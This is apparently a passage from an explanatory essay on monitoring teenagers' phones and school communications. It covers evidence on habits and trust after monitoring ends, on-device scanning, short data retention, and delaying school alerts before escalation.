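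One explanation is that staff had come to clean their hands because they were being monitored, and stopped making the effort when the monitoring ended. The researchers did not choose at random which units stopped monitoring, so those units may have had other problems, such as managers who had lost interest in hygiene. The study also concerns adults doing a routine task under monitoring they knew about. It is only weak evidence about teenagers, but a mother who removes a monitoring app and finds her son more careless for a while should not assume that he always needed it, because the app may have kept him from developing habits of his own.

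If she had installed the app in secret, she would also have to regain his trust. It is hard to find a study that tracked whether people's trust recovered after they discovered covert monitoring. The nearest evidence comes from a laboratory money game by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006). Players whose partner had treated them badly came to trust that partner again after a run of good behavior. When the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good behavior. The result may be too pessimistic for families, because parents have years to make amends and the players had only a few rounds with a stranger. It still suggests that an apology for the monitoring should also address the secrecy.

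### Designs that make reversal easier

An app can analyze messages on the phone without sending them to its maker. Apple's Communication Safety feature checks for nude images on a child's device this way. If the boy's app worked like this, deleting it would remove nearly everything except the alerts that had already reached his mother. But no trained reviewer could check a flag before she saw it, so she would probably receive more false alarms.

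Short retention protects people even when a company later faces a lawsuit or bankruptcy. The 2025 preservation order did not affect business customers who had arranged for OpenAI to store none of their conversations, because there was nothing to preserve. A company that keeps flagged messages for 30 days instead of two years holds about one twenty-fourth as many at any given time, which leaves fewer for a court to demand or a buyer to acquire. It could still make an exception for the few cases that reviewers have confirmed and keep those longer.

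Delaying escalation prevents irreversible consequences. When nobody appears to be in danger, a school could ask the student about the message and wait a day before opening a file or telling parents. Such a rule might have cleared up hundreds of alerts in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district, where most alerts were not real problems.

The delay puts students at risk when their alerts look less urgent than they are. Suppose a school delays 1,000 alerts and students explain 500 of them satisfactorily, but five of the rest concern someone in serious danger. Help in those five cases arrives a day late. The school could reduce that risk by immediately sending any alert that mentions suicide, abuse or a threat, and by waiting an hour instead of a day when the student is in the building.

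The boy's song would not have qualified for a day's delay, because it described an attack on a school. But his mother could have gone to his room and asked him about it before she picked up the phone.
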